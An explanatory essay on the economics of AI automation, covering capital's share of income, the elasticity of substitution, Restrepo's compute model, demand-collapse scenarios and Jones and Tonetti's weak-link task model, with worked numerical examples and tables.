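# Whether capital keeps its value as AI automates production, and what would happen to market power, ownership and globalisation

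## What it means for capital to keep its value

In economics, capital means everything productive other than human labour, such as machines, buildings, computer chips and software. A country's yearly income is split between the owners of capital and workers, and workers have long received roughly 60% of it. AI systems consist of chips and software, so they count as capital, and they now do much work that only people could do a few years ago. Economists and AI writers disagree sharply about where this leads. Some expect the owners of capital to receive nearly all income. Others expect capital to become so plentiful that it earns little, or expect the owners of the next kind of asset to displace today's owners. The answer matters to anyone with savings, to firms that hope to gain a lead by investing, and to countries whose main resource is their people's labour.

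People disagree about whether capital will keep its value partly because they mean different things by "capital" and by "value".

### Machines, money, shares and land

Capital goods are things people have built to produce other things, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. Financial capital is money and securities, which can buy capital goods or pay for the services of an AI system. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) uses "capital" for both. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any work a person can.) This suits an argument about power, since a rich buyer can turn money into machines easily enough, but it is much less suited to forecasting the value of a particular asset. One reader of the essay objected that cash holds its value only as far as central banks allow, and might buy little in an economy run by AI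 systems. A nuclear power plant that supplies those systems, the reader argued, should be worth a lot, provided its owners get to keep it.

The OECD's statistical handbook *Measuring Capital* (2009) starts from the observation that physical capital is wealth and also provides services in production. A server, for example, has a price, which appears in its owner's accounts, and it delivers hours of computation. The price can fall by half while the hours of computation stay the same.

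A company share is a claim on what the firm has left after paying its workers, suppliers and lenders. Some of that profit comes from equipment, but some may come from a patent, a brand or technology that competitors lack. Shares can therefore gain value without the firm buying new machines, and can be worthless even if it owns many.

Nobody can manufacture much more land, oil, ore or other natural resources, so their owners do not face the flood of new supply that chip owners face. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay that rereads Thomas Piketty's 2013 book on inequality with AI in mind, Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%. They also show how differently two kinds of property might fare. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The pasture might one day hold solar panels or robot factories,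 while the house provides only housing and takes no part in making chips, robots or energy.

Land also makes wealth statistics harder to interpret. If rich foreigners bid up house prices in a city, measured wealth rises even though the city has no more productive equipment. Stiglitz (2015), in *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals*, found that saving alone could not account for the rise of wealth relative to income, and traced much of the gap to rents on land, market power and intellectual property. Ravi Kanbur and Joseph Stiglitz, quoted in Equitable Growth's *What New Theories of Distribution and Growth Do We Need?*, concluded that Piketty's wealth figures measure control over resources rather than productive capital. A rise in household wealth is therefore poor evidence that there are more machines or that machines earn more.

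### Four questions in one

"Will capital keep its value?" can be about capital's share of income, which is the fraction of national income that goes to owners rather than workers. It can be about the return on capital, which is what an asset earns in a year, less depreciation and any fall in its price, divided by what it cost. It can be about the price at which someone could sell an asset they already hold. Or it can be about whether having more money than its rivals gives a firm a lasting advantage.

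An invented town shows how much these can differ. It has ten self-driving delivery vans. Each costs $100,000 and earns $20,000 a year after running costs. The town's workers together earn $300,000 a year, so total income is $500,000 and the van owners' share is 40%.

Some years later the town has a hundred vans, ten times as many as before. They compete for deliveries, so each now earns only $11,800 a year, but together they earn their owners $1.18 million. Wages have risen to $560,000, and capital's share has risen to 68%. Factories have also got better at building vans, and a new one now costs $50,000. An old van that does the same job can't sell for more than that, so anyone who bought at the old price has lost half of it. A newcomer who buys a van now makes nearly 24% a year (leaving aside wear and further price falls), more than the 20% the first owners made. No delivery firm has an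 edge over the others, because they can all buy the same van at the same price.

Capital as a whole did very well in this town, but the people who owned the first ten vans did well only if they kept buying more. Trammell and Patel think a similar split is possible in the stock market. They expect automation to raise an index fund's dividends, but say that share prices may still fall.

Now suppose one firm owns the only site where vans can charge. It can set a fee far above what it needs to keep the site open. Economists call the excess a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep an input in use, which the owner gets because the input is scarce or competition is limited. If rivals cannot build a second site for decades, the firm also has a moat, an advantage that protects its profits for a long time. The competition question is about moats, and owning many vans does not give a firm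 one.

The return needs more care than the other three, because a machine can earn a large income and still be a bad investment. According to the OECD manual, the owner of a rented machine has to charge for more than depreciation. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, splits the yearly cost of owning a machine into the interest the money could have earned elsewhere, physical wear, and obsolescence, which is the loss of resale value when a better model comes out. On Albrecht's rough figures for AI hardware, a $100,000 machine costs its owner $5,000 a year in lost interest, perhaps $5,000 in wear, and $20,000 to $30,000 in obsolescence. It has to bring in $30,000 or more a year to do as well as a bond. Fast progress in AI raises the return by making new machines more useful, but also lowers it by making old ones obsolete sooner.

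### Why more capital usually earns less per unit

The vans earned less as they multiplied because of diminishing returns. The marginal product of capital is the extra output from one more unit when everything else stays the same, and it usually shrinks as units are added. In Trammell and Patel's example, a third hammer helps a worker less than the first two did, because the worker has two hands. In a competitive market, a firm will pay only as much to use a machine as the machine adds to the firm's output, so the marginal product also determines what each machine can earn.

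Albrecht stresses that the value of additional capital shrinks even without a physical limit. The trillionth chip may calculate as well as the first, but buyers will pay less for it because they have already met their most pressing needs.

Whether owners as a group gain or lose depends on how fast the marginal product of capital falls as capital accumulates. Trammell and Patel imagine a few people who own all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new well earns more but slightly lowers the price of water for the others. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price has fallen by even more. Their combined income is then lower than when they began, and the gain has gone to the people who drink the water.

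Computing has behaved rather like that water. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a 2026 conversation with two economists, Patel mentions a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. Trammell's gloomy version of Moore's law is that the value of a computation halves every 18 months. Recently, though, Patel notes, an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, has cost more to rent than it did three years earlier, despite better chips and far more of them, because smarter models can do more valuable work on it. This shows that demand from new uses can grow faster than supply, at least for a while, though one chip's rental price over three years cannot settle how the whole economy will behave.

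### The elasticity of substitution

Economists summarise all this in one number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms swap one for the other. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. If they use 5% more, it is about 0.5. When σ is above one, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and the input that becomes more plentiful receives a larger share of income. When σ is below one, they are gross complements, and the more plentiful input receives a smaller share, as the well-owners did.

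The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function, which Kenneth Arrow and colleagues introduced in 1961. Growiec and Muck (2019), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, write it in this form:

y = y₀ × [π₀ × (k/k₀)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − π₀)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y is output per worker, k is capital per worker, π is capital's share of income, and a small zero marks the value at the start. If markets are competitive, so that capital and labour each earn their marginal product, a simple rule for the shares follows:

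π/(1 − π) = π₀/(1 − π₀) × (k/k₀)^((σ−1)/σ)

When capital per worker grows by some factor, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is multiplied by that factor raised to the power (σ−1)/σ.

If capital's share of income starts at 40%, the ratio of capital's share to labour's is 40/60, or two thirds. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so doubling capital per worker halves the ratio to one third, and capital's share falls to 25%. With σ = 2 the exponent is one half, so the same doubling multiplies the ratio by the square root of two, and capital's share rises to about 49%. The table also shows the effect of a tenfold increase, and the income per machine and per worker that the formula implies if technology doesn't change.

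| σ | Capital per worker | Capital's share | Income per unit of capital | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | doubles | 25% | down 61% | up 56% |
| 0.5 | grows tenfold | 6% | down 98% | up 144% |
| 2 | doubles | 49% | down 18% | up 17% |
| 2 | grows tenfold | 68% | down 41% | up 86% |

The last row is the town with the vans. In every row, wages rise and each unit of capital earns less, even where capital's share goes up and labour's goes down. A falling labour share therefore does not by itself mean falling pay. Pay may still fall if new technology lets machines take over what workers do, but in this formula, adding more machines does not lower it.

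How far a machine's income can fall also depends on σ. With σ = 0.5, it falls towards zero as machines are added, and output per worker can never exceed about 1.7 times its starting level because there are too few people to use the machines. With σ = 2, a machine's income never falls below 40% of its starting level, and output can keep growing by adding capital alone.

Albrecht's main complaint about the debate is that people go from saying capital's share will rise to saying it will reach 100%. Under the rule, with σ = 2, capital per worker has to grow roughly 800-fold before capital's share reaches 95%, and roughly 22,000-fold before it reaches 99%. Whether savers would keep investing for that long depends on the return.

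The formula lumps all capital together and omits rents, moats and the price of assets that people already own. The value of σ may also change over time. Growiec and Muck reject a constant σ for the post-war United States, although their estimates of it stay below one, as do most others for that country.

### What AI changes

Those estimates describe machines that needed people. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell argues that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated, because every product has workers all along its supply chain. When those workers are counted, capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics is only about half. More machines have therefore always meant more demand for the people who build, run and repair them.

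AI could break that link. L Rudolf L describes AI as making capital "a more and more general substitute for labour". When a firm replaces a bookkeeper with an AI service, money that used to be paid as wages goes to the owners of software and data centres. National accounts will also record that money as income from capital. *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, a presentation by Strassner at the International Monetary Fund, lists AI as a subcategory of computer software, which statisticians already treat as a fixed asset. In the formula, capital's greater ability to replace labour appears as a higher σ. Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case, which they call full automation, in which capital is abundant and every good and service has a machine-made version or a close substitute, even if some people still work.

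The writers draw different conclusions from this common ground. Trammell and Patel argue that once human labour no longer limits production, the owners of capital will receive nearly all income. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, describes how labour could keep its share if buyers continue to pay extra for goods and services that people helped produce. L Rudolf L expects money to secure a permanent lead because it will directly buy superhuman work. One of L Rudolf L's readers replies that rich companies do not reliably beat new competitors today and that nobody has shown why AI would change that. Beren predicts in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that present owners will lose out much as the landed aristocracy did in the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways outgrew farmland faster than landowners moved their money.

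## The case that owners of capital will receive nearly all income

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers. He changed his mind two years later, adding a chapter to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* which argued that replacing workers with machines is "often very injurious" to them.

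His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers who produce food and other necessities. They produce £15,000 of goods a year, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and £7,500 of goods. He is as rich as before and takes his usual £2,000, but that leaves £5,500 to pay workers the following year instead of £13,000. The machine keeps his profit at £2,000, so he has no reason to return to the old method. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, uses the modern term for this, capital-biased technological change, which raises demand for capital, lowers demand for labour and can push wages down while GDP rises.

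According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the cotton industry probably changed Ricardo's mind. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. The cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, so many former spinners found good work at handlooms. Then power looms automated weaving too, and handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

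Ricardo still expected the harm to pass in most cases. Cheaper goods would let owners save more, and they would use the savings to hire people, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" or built without them. That prediction has held up fairly well. In the conversation with Patel, Imas says that machines did take the jobs of Ricardo's day, yet the share of prime-age Americans in work is now higher than at any time except around 2000, because people spent what they saved on services. But in a letter of June 1821 Ricardo also considered the case from which the modern argument starts, in which machines could do all the work that people did, and concluded that there would then be no demand for labour.

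### Piketty's claim, moved into the future

Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* argued that without strong redistribution, wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. The rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns, so their fortunes grow faster than wages. Their returns are higher partly because a large fund can hire better managers. Between 1980 and 2010, larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, and the largest earned unusually high returns.

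Concentrated wealth makes incomes much more unequal only if that wealth brings in a large share of all income. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, with almost no effect on income inequality. Piketty's argument therefore also required capital's share of income to rise as capital accumulates, which happens only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. He thought it had been above one for centuries. Trammell and Patel agree with most economists that it was below one, but they argue that Piketty will probably be right about the future.

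The argument begins with why the gap between the rich and everyone else has not already grown without limit. As long as production needs workers, adding machines lowers the return on each one and raises wages. Inequality that comes from accumulating capital therefore corrects itself, though inequality may grow for other reasons.

Under full automation, owners can keep adding robots without driving down what robots earn. The thousandth robot is about as useful as the hundredth, because it doesn't need a person to operate it. Income from capital then outgrows wages, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. Trammell and Patel note that this holds even if some people are still paid to sing or play football, as long as buyers do not shift heavily to such human work once machine-made goods become plentiful.

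Trammell and Patel argue that firms would automate everything even if doing so were very expensive. If labour kept at least 30% of income while income per person grew forever, wages would have to grow forever too. A year of human work would eventually cost more than any machine that could replace it, whatever the machine's price, and firms would buy the machine. So if a replacement exists at some finite price, growth and a stable labour share cannot both last. The finite price is the assumption most open to challenge, since buyers of some services may want a human being and accept no substitute.

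thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises ("This is basic math") but lists several that the essay leaves unstated. People have to survive, they have to remain the main owners of capital, and someone has to enforce property claims of any size. These premises matter a great deal for the forecast that today's rich families will own the future. The claim about capital's share needs less, because the share can approach 100% whoever the owners turn out to be.

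### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches the same result with a formal model that assumes little about how an economy combines its inputs. It treats production as a long list of kinds of work, any of which people or computers might do. The amount of each kind that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute (computing resources) that goes into this work, and α is the amount of compute that replaces one person. If α is infinite, computers cannot do the work at all. Restrepo assumes that every α eventually becomes finite, which is how he defines AGI, and that total compute grows without limit. For physical work, Q also includes energy and lets computers operate machinery. A therapist's human touch becomes a very high α. Restrepo's reasoning is that a patient would eventually give up the human therapist for a tireless system that matches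 the best therapists in the world and is available at any hour.

Some kinds of work are weak links, meaning that their scarcity limits output however plentiful everything else is. Restrepo calls them bottlenecks and suggests food, energy, logistics and national security as examples. The economy cannot grow forever unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too, or its price rises without limit. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy could grow forever with a fixed amount of it and its price would stay within bounds. The arts and hospitality may be supplementary, and Restrepo says academic economics may be too.

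Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose that only people produced food. Their number is fixed, so food would become more expensive as the rest of the economy grew. Eventually its price would exceed the cost of the compute needed to produce it, and computers would start producing food too. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck. Supplementary work doesn't necessarily become expensive enough for computers to take it up, so people may remain the only ones doing some of it.

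Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, output becomes a sum:

Y = A × (Q + human compute-equivalents) + N

A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. The human compute-equivalents are the number of workers multiplied by the compute each one saves. N is the contribution of workers whose skills suit the supplementary jobs left to people, and it can never exceed what the compute needed to replace those workers would produce.

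An invented economy of 100 people shows where the sum comes from. It has two kinds of work, calculation and judgement, and its output is the square root of the product of their amounts. One unit of compute does one unit of calculation. Each person supplies one unit of judgement, which at first no computer can do. Then somebody develops an AI system that can do one person's judgement with ten units of compute.

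| Compute | Output, people only | Wage, people only | Output with AI judgement | Wage with AI judgement | Labour's share with AI judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 316 | 1.58 | 316 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.00 | 1,739 | 1.58 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 15.81 | 15,970 | 1.58 | 1% |

When only people can judge, multiplying compute by ten multiplies output by about three, and half of all income always goes to wages. With the AI system, the economy behaves as though it had a single pool of compute, with people supplying 1,000 of the units, divided between the two jobs in the best proportion. Raising compute from 10,000 to 100,000 units then multiplies output by about nine, and none of the gain goes to wages.

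Inputs that simply add up are perfect substitutes, so the elasticity of substitution is infinite. As capital per worker grows, capital's share therefore rises much faster than under the moderate values in the earlier formula. For the share to rise from 40% to 99%, capital per worker has to grow about 150-fold, compared with about 22,000-fold when the elasticity is two.

### Why people keep their jobs and lose their share

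Everyone in the invented economy still has work. Each worker does what would otherwise take ten units of compute, which frees those units for other uses, where each adds about 0.158 to output. The wage is therefore 1.58. It stays above zero as long as compute is worth something, but it cannot rise above the cost of ten units, however rich the economy becomes.

People in supplementary jobs do no better. If hotel staff earned more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, hotels would automate their jobs. In Restrepo's model, only people do these jobs, because their pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

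Trade between people and AI keeps people employed, but it does not protect their share of income. Under Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to produce. In the same way, people could specialise in the work where AI has the smallest lead, as all 100 people in the invented economy do by working on judgement. But their speciality may not stay expensive. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger, it makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price. With 10,000 units of compute, the AI system supplies 450 units of judgement next to the people's 100, and nobody pays a person more for judgement than the same amount costs from the AI system.

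In the model, labour's share of income also cannot exceed human compute-equivalents divided by the sum of total compute and human compute-equivalents. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and cites estimates of between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ for one human brain. At the lower estimate, eight billion people come to 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second. When computers reach the same total, labour's share can be at most half. The table shows how much the brain estimate matters.

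| Total compute (operations per second) | Ceiling on labour's share if a brain does 10¹⁶ | Ceiling if a brain does 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 99% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.8% |

With today's compute of 10²¹, the ceiling is practically 100%, so it doesn't constrain anything yet. If compute doubled every year, it would take about 23 years to reach 10²⁸. The higher brain estimate calls for a hundred times more compute, which adds about seven years. This uncertainty therefore affects the date much more than the eventual outcome. A bigger weakness is that the brain's speed is only a stand-in for α. The compute needed to replace a plumber or a judge depends on the software, which could require far more or far fewer operations than a brain.

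### Growth from capital alone

The AI system also keeps the return on compute from falling as compute grows. While only people can judge, one more unit of compute adds 0.16 to output when there are 1,000 units, 0.05 when there are 10,000, and less than 0.02 when there are 100,000. With AI judgement, it adds 0.158 at all three levels.

In standard growth theory, saving alone cannot keep an economy growing. Each new machine earns less than the one before, until all investment goes on replacing worn-out machines and only better technology can raise output per person. If machines can build and run more machines, saving alone can sustain growth. Economists write this as Y = A × K, where Y is output, K is the stock of capital and A is the output per unit of capital. If every $100 of machinery produces $30 of output a year and loses $5 to wear, and the owners reinvest half the output, the stock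 grows by $10 for every $100. Output then grows by 10% a year for as long as they keep reinvesting at that rate, and the return after wear stays at 25%. Trammell and Patel note that this doesn't require any single factory to copy itself, as long as the whole supply chain can do so without workers.

Better technology would then raise the growth rate. If a new design got $40 from the same machinery, growth would rise to 15% and stay there. Trammell thinks, however, that a constant stream of new kinds of goods might slow the acceleration or even block it. The 25% also assumes that machines keep their price. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell imagines one robot turning into a hundred within a year while the price of robots collapses. The owner's return would be nearly 10,000% counted in robots, but might be very small in terms of what those robots could buy.

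In Restrepo's model, output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI systems also do the scientific work, output grows faster by a factor of 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30% a year. Restrepo concludes that AGI need not set off a growth explosion. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so the model cannot show what happens if a richer economy builds data centres faster.

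### Objections from Restrepo's discussants

That assumption is one of four points about the model that Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise in *Discussion*. Computing became cheap mainly because chips became more efficient, and this progress has slowed. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms have made up for much of the slowdown. For language models, they had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023. But chips and algorithms can improve only so far, and without further improvement, more compute requires proportionally more spending. Firms might then keep hiring people long after AI systems could do their jobs.

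Thompson and colleagues accept that computers may never replace some work. Nobody wants to watch a computer simulate an athlete's struggle, for example, so some values of α may be infinite. They show that growth can continue anyway, provided that computers can do enough of the other work and that the economy can expand without more athletes. They worry more about the assumption of constant returns, which means that doubling every input doubles output. The assumption could fail because no amount of human or machine work makes more rare earth minerals, or because people spend their money differently as they get richer.

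The sharpest disagreement is about whether workers gain. Restrepo argues that as a group they cannot lose, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. But the baseline for that argument is an economy with no compute at all. Today's workers already earn more because they have computers to work with, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that moving from here to full automation would raise their pay. The invented economy is consistent with their doubt, since the wage falls at once from 5.00 to 1.58 if AI judgement arrives when there are already 10,000 units of compute. Restrepo also allows for such drops during the transition when software is the constraint on automation. If compute is the constraint instead, total wages rise smoothly to their ceiling and stay there.

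### Who would buy the output?

An apparent weakness of this position is that, if workers earn a shrinking share of income, there may be too few buyers for what the machines make. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) explores this problem in a fictional memo dated June 2028, presented as a scenario rather than a prediction. Firms replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers buy less, so the firms that used to sell to them automate further to protect their margins. American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. Commentators in the story use the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, because machines don't buy consumer goods.

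Shares fell in the days after it appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal within the week.

The main point of Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to Citrini, is that the owners of machines spend money even though machines don't. If labour's share of income drops from 56% to 46%, the other ten percentage points go to owners, who spend some of the money and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment. In Citrini's story, demand collapses while AI companies spend hundreds of billions on data centres, but that spending is also demand. An economy that grows through capital alone would likewise sell much of its output as machines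 for making more machines.

Somebody must receive the income from production, but they may not use it. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* examines what it would take for output to shrink. It starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts, and each owner wants only ten of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so the island produces only the 200 items a day that the owners want, although the machines could produce 10,000.

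In Imas's numerical version of the model, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Labour starts with 60% of income, and output is 100. Imas then cuts labour's share to 5% and adds a little spending because prices have fallen. Output drops to about 52. By the same formula, output would begin to shrink once labour's share fell below about 57%, so it can shrink without a collapse in wages. The result depends on this version having no investment, which means the money owners save is never spent.

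Once investment is included, heavier saving normally pushes interest rates down until firms borrow the money and invest it. To keep output at 100 in Imas's example, investment would have to grow from 15% of output to more than half. If interest rates could not fall far enough, output would drop to about 37. That drop would require nearly total automation, owners who run out of things to buy, savings that sit idle, and governments that do nothing. Imas thinks this combination is very unlikely and expects weak demand to slow AI-driven growth, not reverse it. Patel finds it hard to imagine a world with AGI where nobody wants to build more data centres. Idle savings are also hard to reconcile with the growth model above, where a new machine always earns 25%. A slump could still happen if wages fell faster than firms could find uses for the savings.

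Output could also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the young save part of their wages for retirement and those savings pay for the economy's machines. Longer-lasting software raises programmers' pay at first but later puts them out of work, because the old code still works. Wages fall, so savings fall, and eventually there are fewer machines. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then ends up 4.2% below where it started, with physical capital down by 65% and wages down by 25%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. In Trammell and Patel's economy, owners must do that saving once wages no longer supply it, and they expect the rich to keep saving more than everyone else, as they have in the past.

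## The case that scarce human work keeps its share

Restrepo's conclusion holds only if computers take over every kind of work that growth depends on. If people keep even a few essential tasks, much the same reasoning leads to the opposite result. Machines become so plentiful that their products cost almost nothing, and buyers spend their money on human work, which is still scarce. Capital would then do most of the production but receive little of the income.

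Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that scarce human work could keep its share because machines may take a very long time to learn the last essential tasks. Imas bases the argument on what buyers want, since part of what they pay for in some services is a human being.

### Production as a chain of tasks

Jones and Tonetti treat production as many tasks, each a weak link. A farm has to till, sow and harvest, and tilling infinitely well does not make up for a failure to sow. They therefore set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are also below one. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the capital-labour figure reflects firms responding to high wages by automating more tasks as well as by using more machines.

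In Restrepo's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour, so each check costs $3. A machine that rents for $24 an hour becomes worth using once it can check eight invoices an hour. The firm gains nothing at first, because a check still costs $3. Once the machine can check 80 an hour, each check costs 30 cents, while a clerk would still manage about ten an hour.

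Automation has two opposing effects on capital's share of income. When a machine takes over a task, income that used to be wages goes to the machine's owner. When the machine then improves, the task gets cheaper, and a firm with a fixed number of invoices to check, for example, spends less on checking them. If machines kept improving but never took over new tasks, capital's share would shrink towards zero.

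Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, capital's share in 2023 would have been practically zero instead of 42%, and the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to estimate which tasks machines did in each decade, and the result depends heavily on the tool's answers. If automation was only half as fast as those answers imply, the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

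The same logic applies within a single job. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose whole job AI can take over.

### What unlimited software would add

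A simple calculation shows how strongly weak links can hold output back. Suppose an economy makes its output Y from software S and everything else R, with weights a and b:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × S^((σ−1)/σ) + b × R^((σ−1)/σ)

In a competitive market, each term's fraction of the total equals that input's share of income. If software earns a share s, the other term makes up 1 − s of the total. When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so the software term shrinks to zero as software becomes unlimited. Only the other term remains, and the new total is 1 − s times the old one:

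(new Y / old Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s

new Y / old Y = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ = 0.5, the exponent in the last line is −1, so unlimited software raises output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. At this value of σ, the economy behaves like a 100-minute job in which software takes two minutes, and infinitely fast software still leaves 98 minutes of other work. Software's owners go from receiving 2% of income to receiving nothing, because nobody pays for something available without limit.

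The gain depends on both σ and the share of income that the tasks earn today.

| Share of income the tasks earn now | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti set the share of all cognitive work at one third, assuming that it earns half of all labour income. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and replacing it adds 19% to GDP. The 19% matches the table at σ = 0.2.

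These gains come from doing a fixed set of tasks without limit. An AI system that writes software can also help machines take over tasks that people do now. The calculation leaves out this effect and faster research. Jones and Tonetti treat the calculation as a first step towards a model that includes both.

### Two speeds and three endings

In the full model, new ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output, and a fixed fraction of output pays for research, which produces more ideas. Growth therefore reinforces itself, but the tasks that people still do slow it down.

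Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. In the slow case, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. The fast case applies the computer industry's gap of 9.5 points to the whole economy. At each speed they try three assumptions about the last tasks, and these assumptions determine where capital's share ends up.

| Tasks left to people in the long run | Capital's share | Growth |
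|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| A remainder that keeps shrinking but never disappears | Stays at about 36% | Climbs towards 19% a year (slow case) or explodes (fast case) |
| 3% of tasks, permanently | Falls to zero | Falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |

In the last row, which is the purest form of the argument, machines do 97% of the tasks and all income ends up with the people who do the other 3%.

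In the slow case, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a steady 2%. The growth paths under the three assumptions are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so economists would not be able to tell from GDP figures which outcome the economy was heading for.

In the fast case, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In the equations, growth then exceeds any limit and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks stay with people for good. No real economy could reach that point. In newer runs, which Jones presented in slides from May 2026, growth is slightly faster in the slow case and clearly faster in the fast one, where it reaches 13%.

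Capital's share stays at about 36% in the middle row even when growth explodes, so explosive growth would not by itself give capital's owners all the income. That stable share is uncertain, though, because it depends on the curve Jones and Tonetti chose for how much harder each further task is for machines. They fitted the curve to capital's share in four years between 1950 and 2023, when machines had taken over at most 81% of tasks, but the outcome depends on the other 19%.

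The first row of the table essentially describes Restrepo's economy, in which machines can eventually do all the essential work at some finite cost. Jones and Tonetti leave open whether machines will ever reach that point. They expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

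### Is automation already faster than this?

The blog Bayesian Investor objects that the model extends a trend from before AI systems became general. The model's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, when most machines did only one kind of task, so each new task needed its own machine. A system that can learn many tasks would automate the remaining ones much faster. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Weak links would still limit growth after 2030, but they would mostly be things like energy. On this view, once people are no longer the weak links, the low elasticity between tasks hardly matters for wages.

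Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of the model. In the model, an idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also does not separately include AI that improves AI, or digital workers that companies can add as quickly as they can pay for them. Coey admits that it is much easier to suggest such changes than to build a model with them.

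People could even become the weak links that firms want to remove. In his conversation with Trammell, Patel imagines production lines designed for AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agrees that a person doing a tenth of the work on such a line might slow down or spoil the rest. A firm might then automate that tenth even if the person's wage was low.

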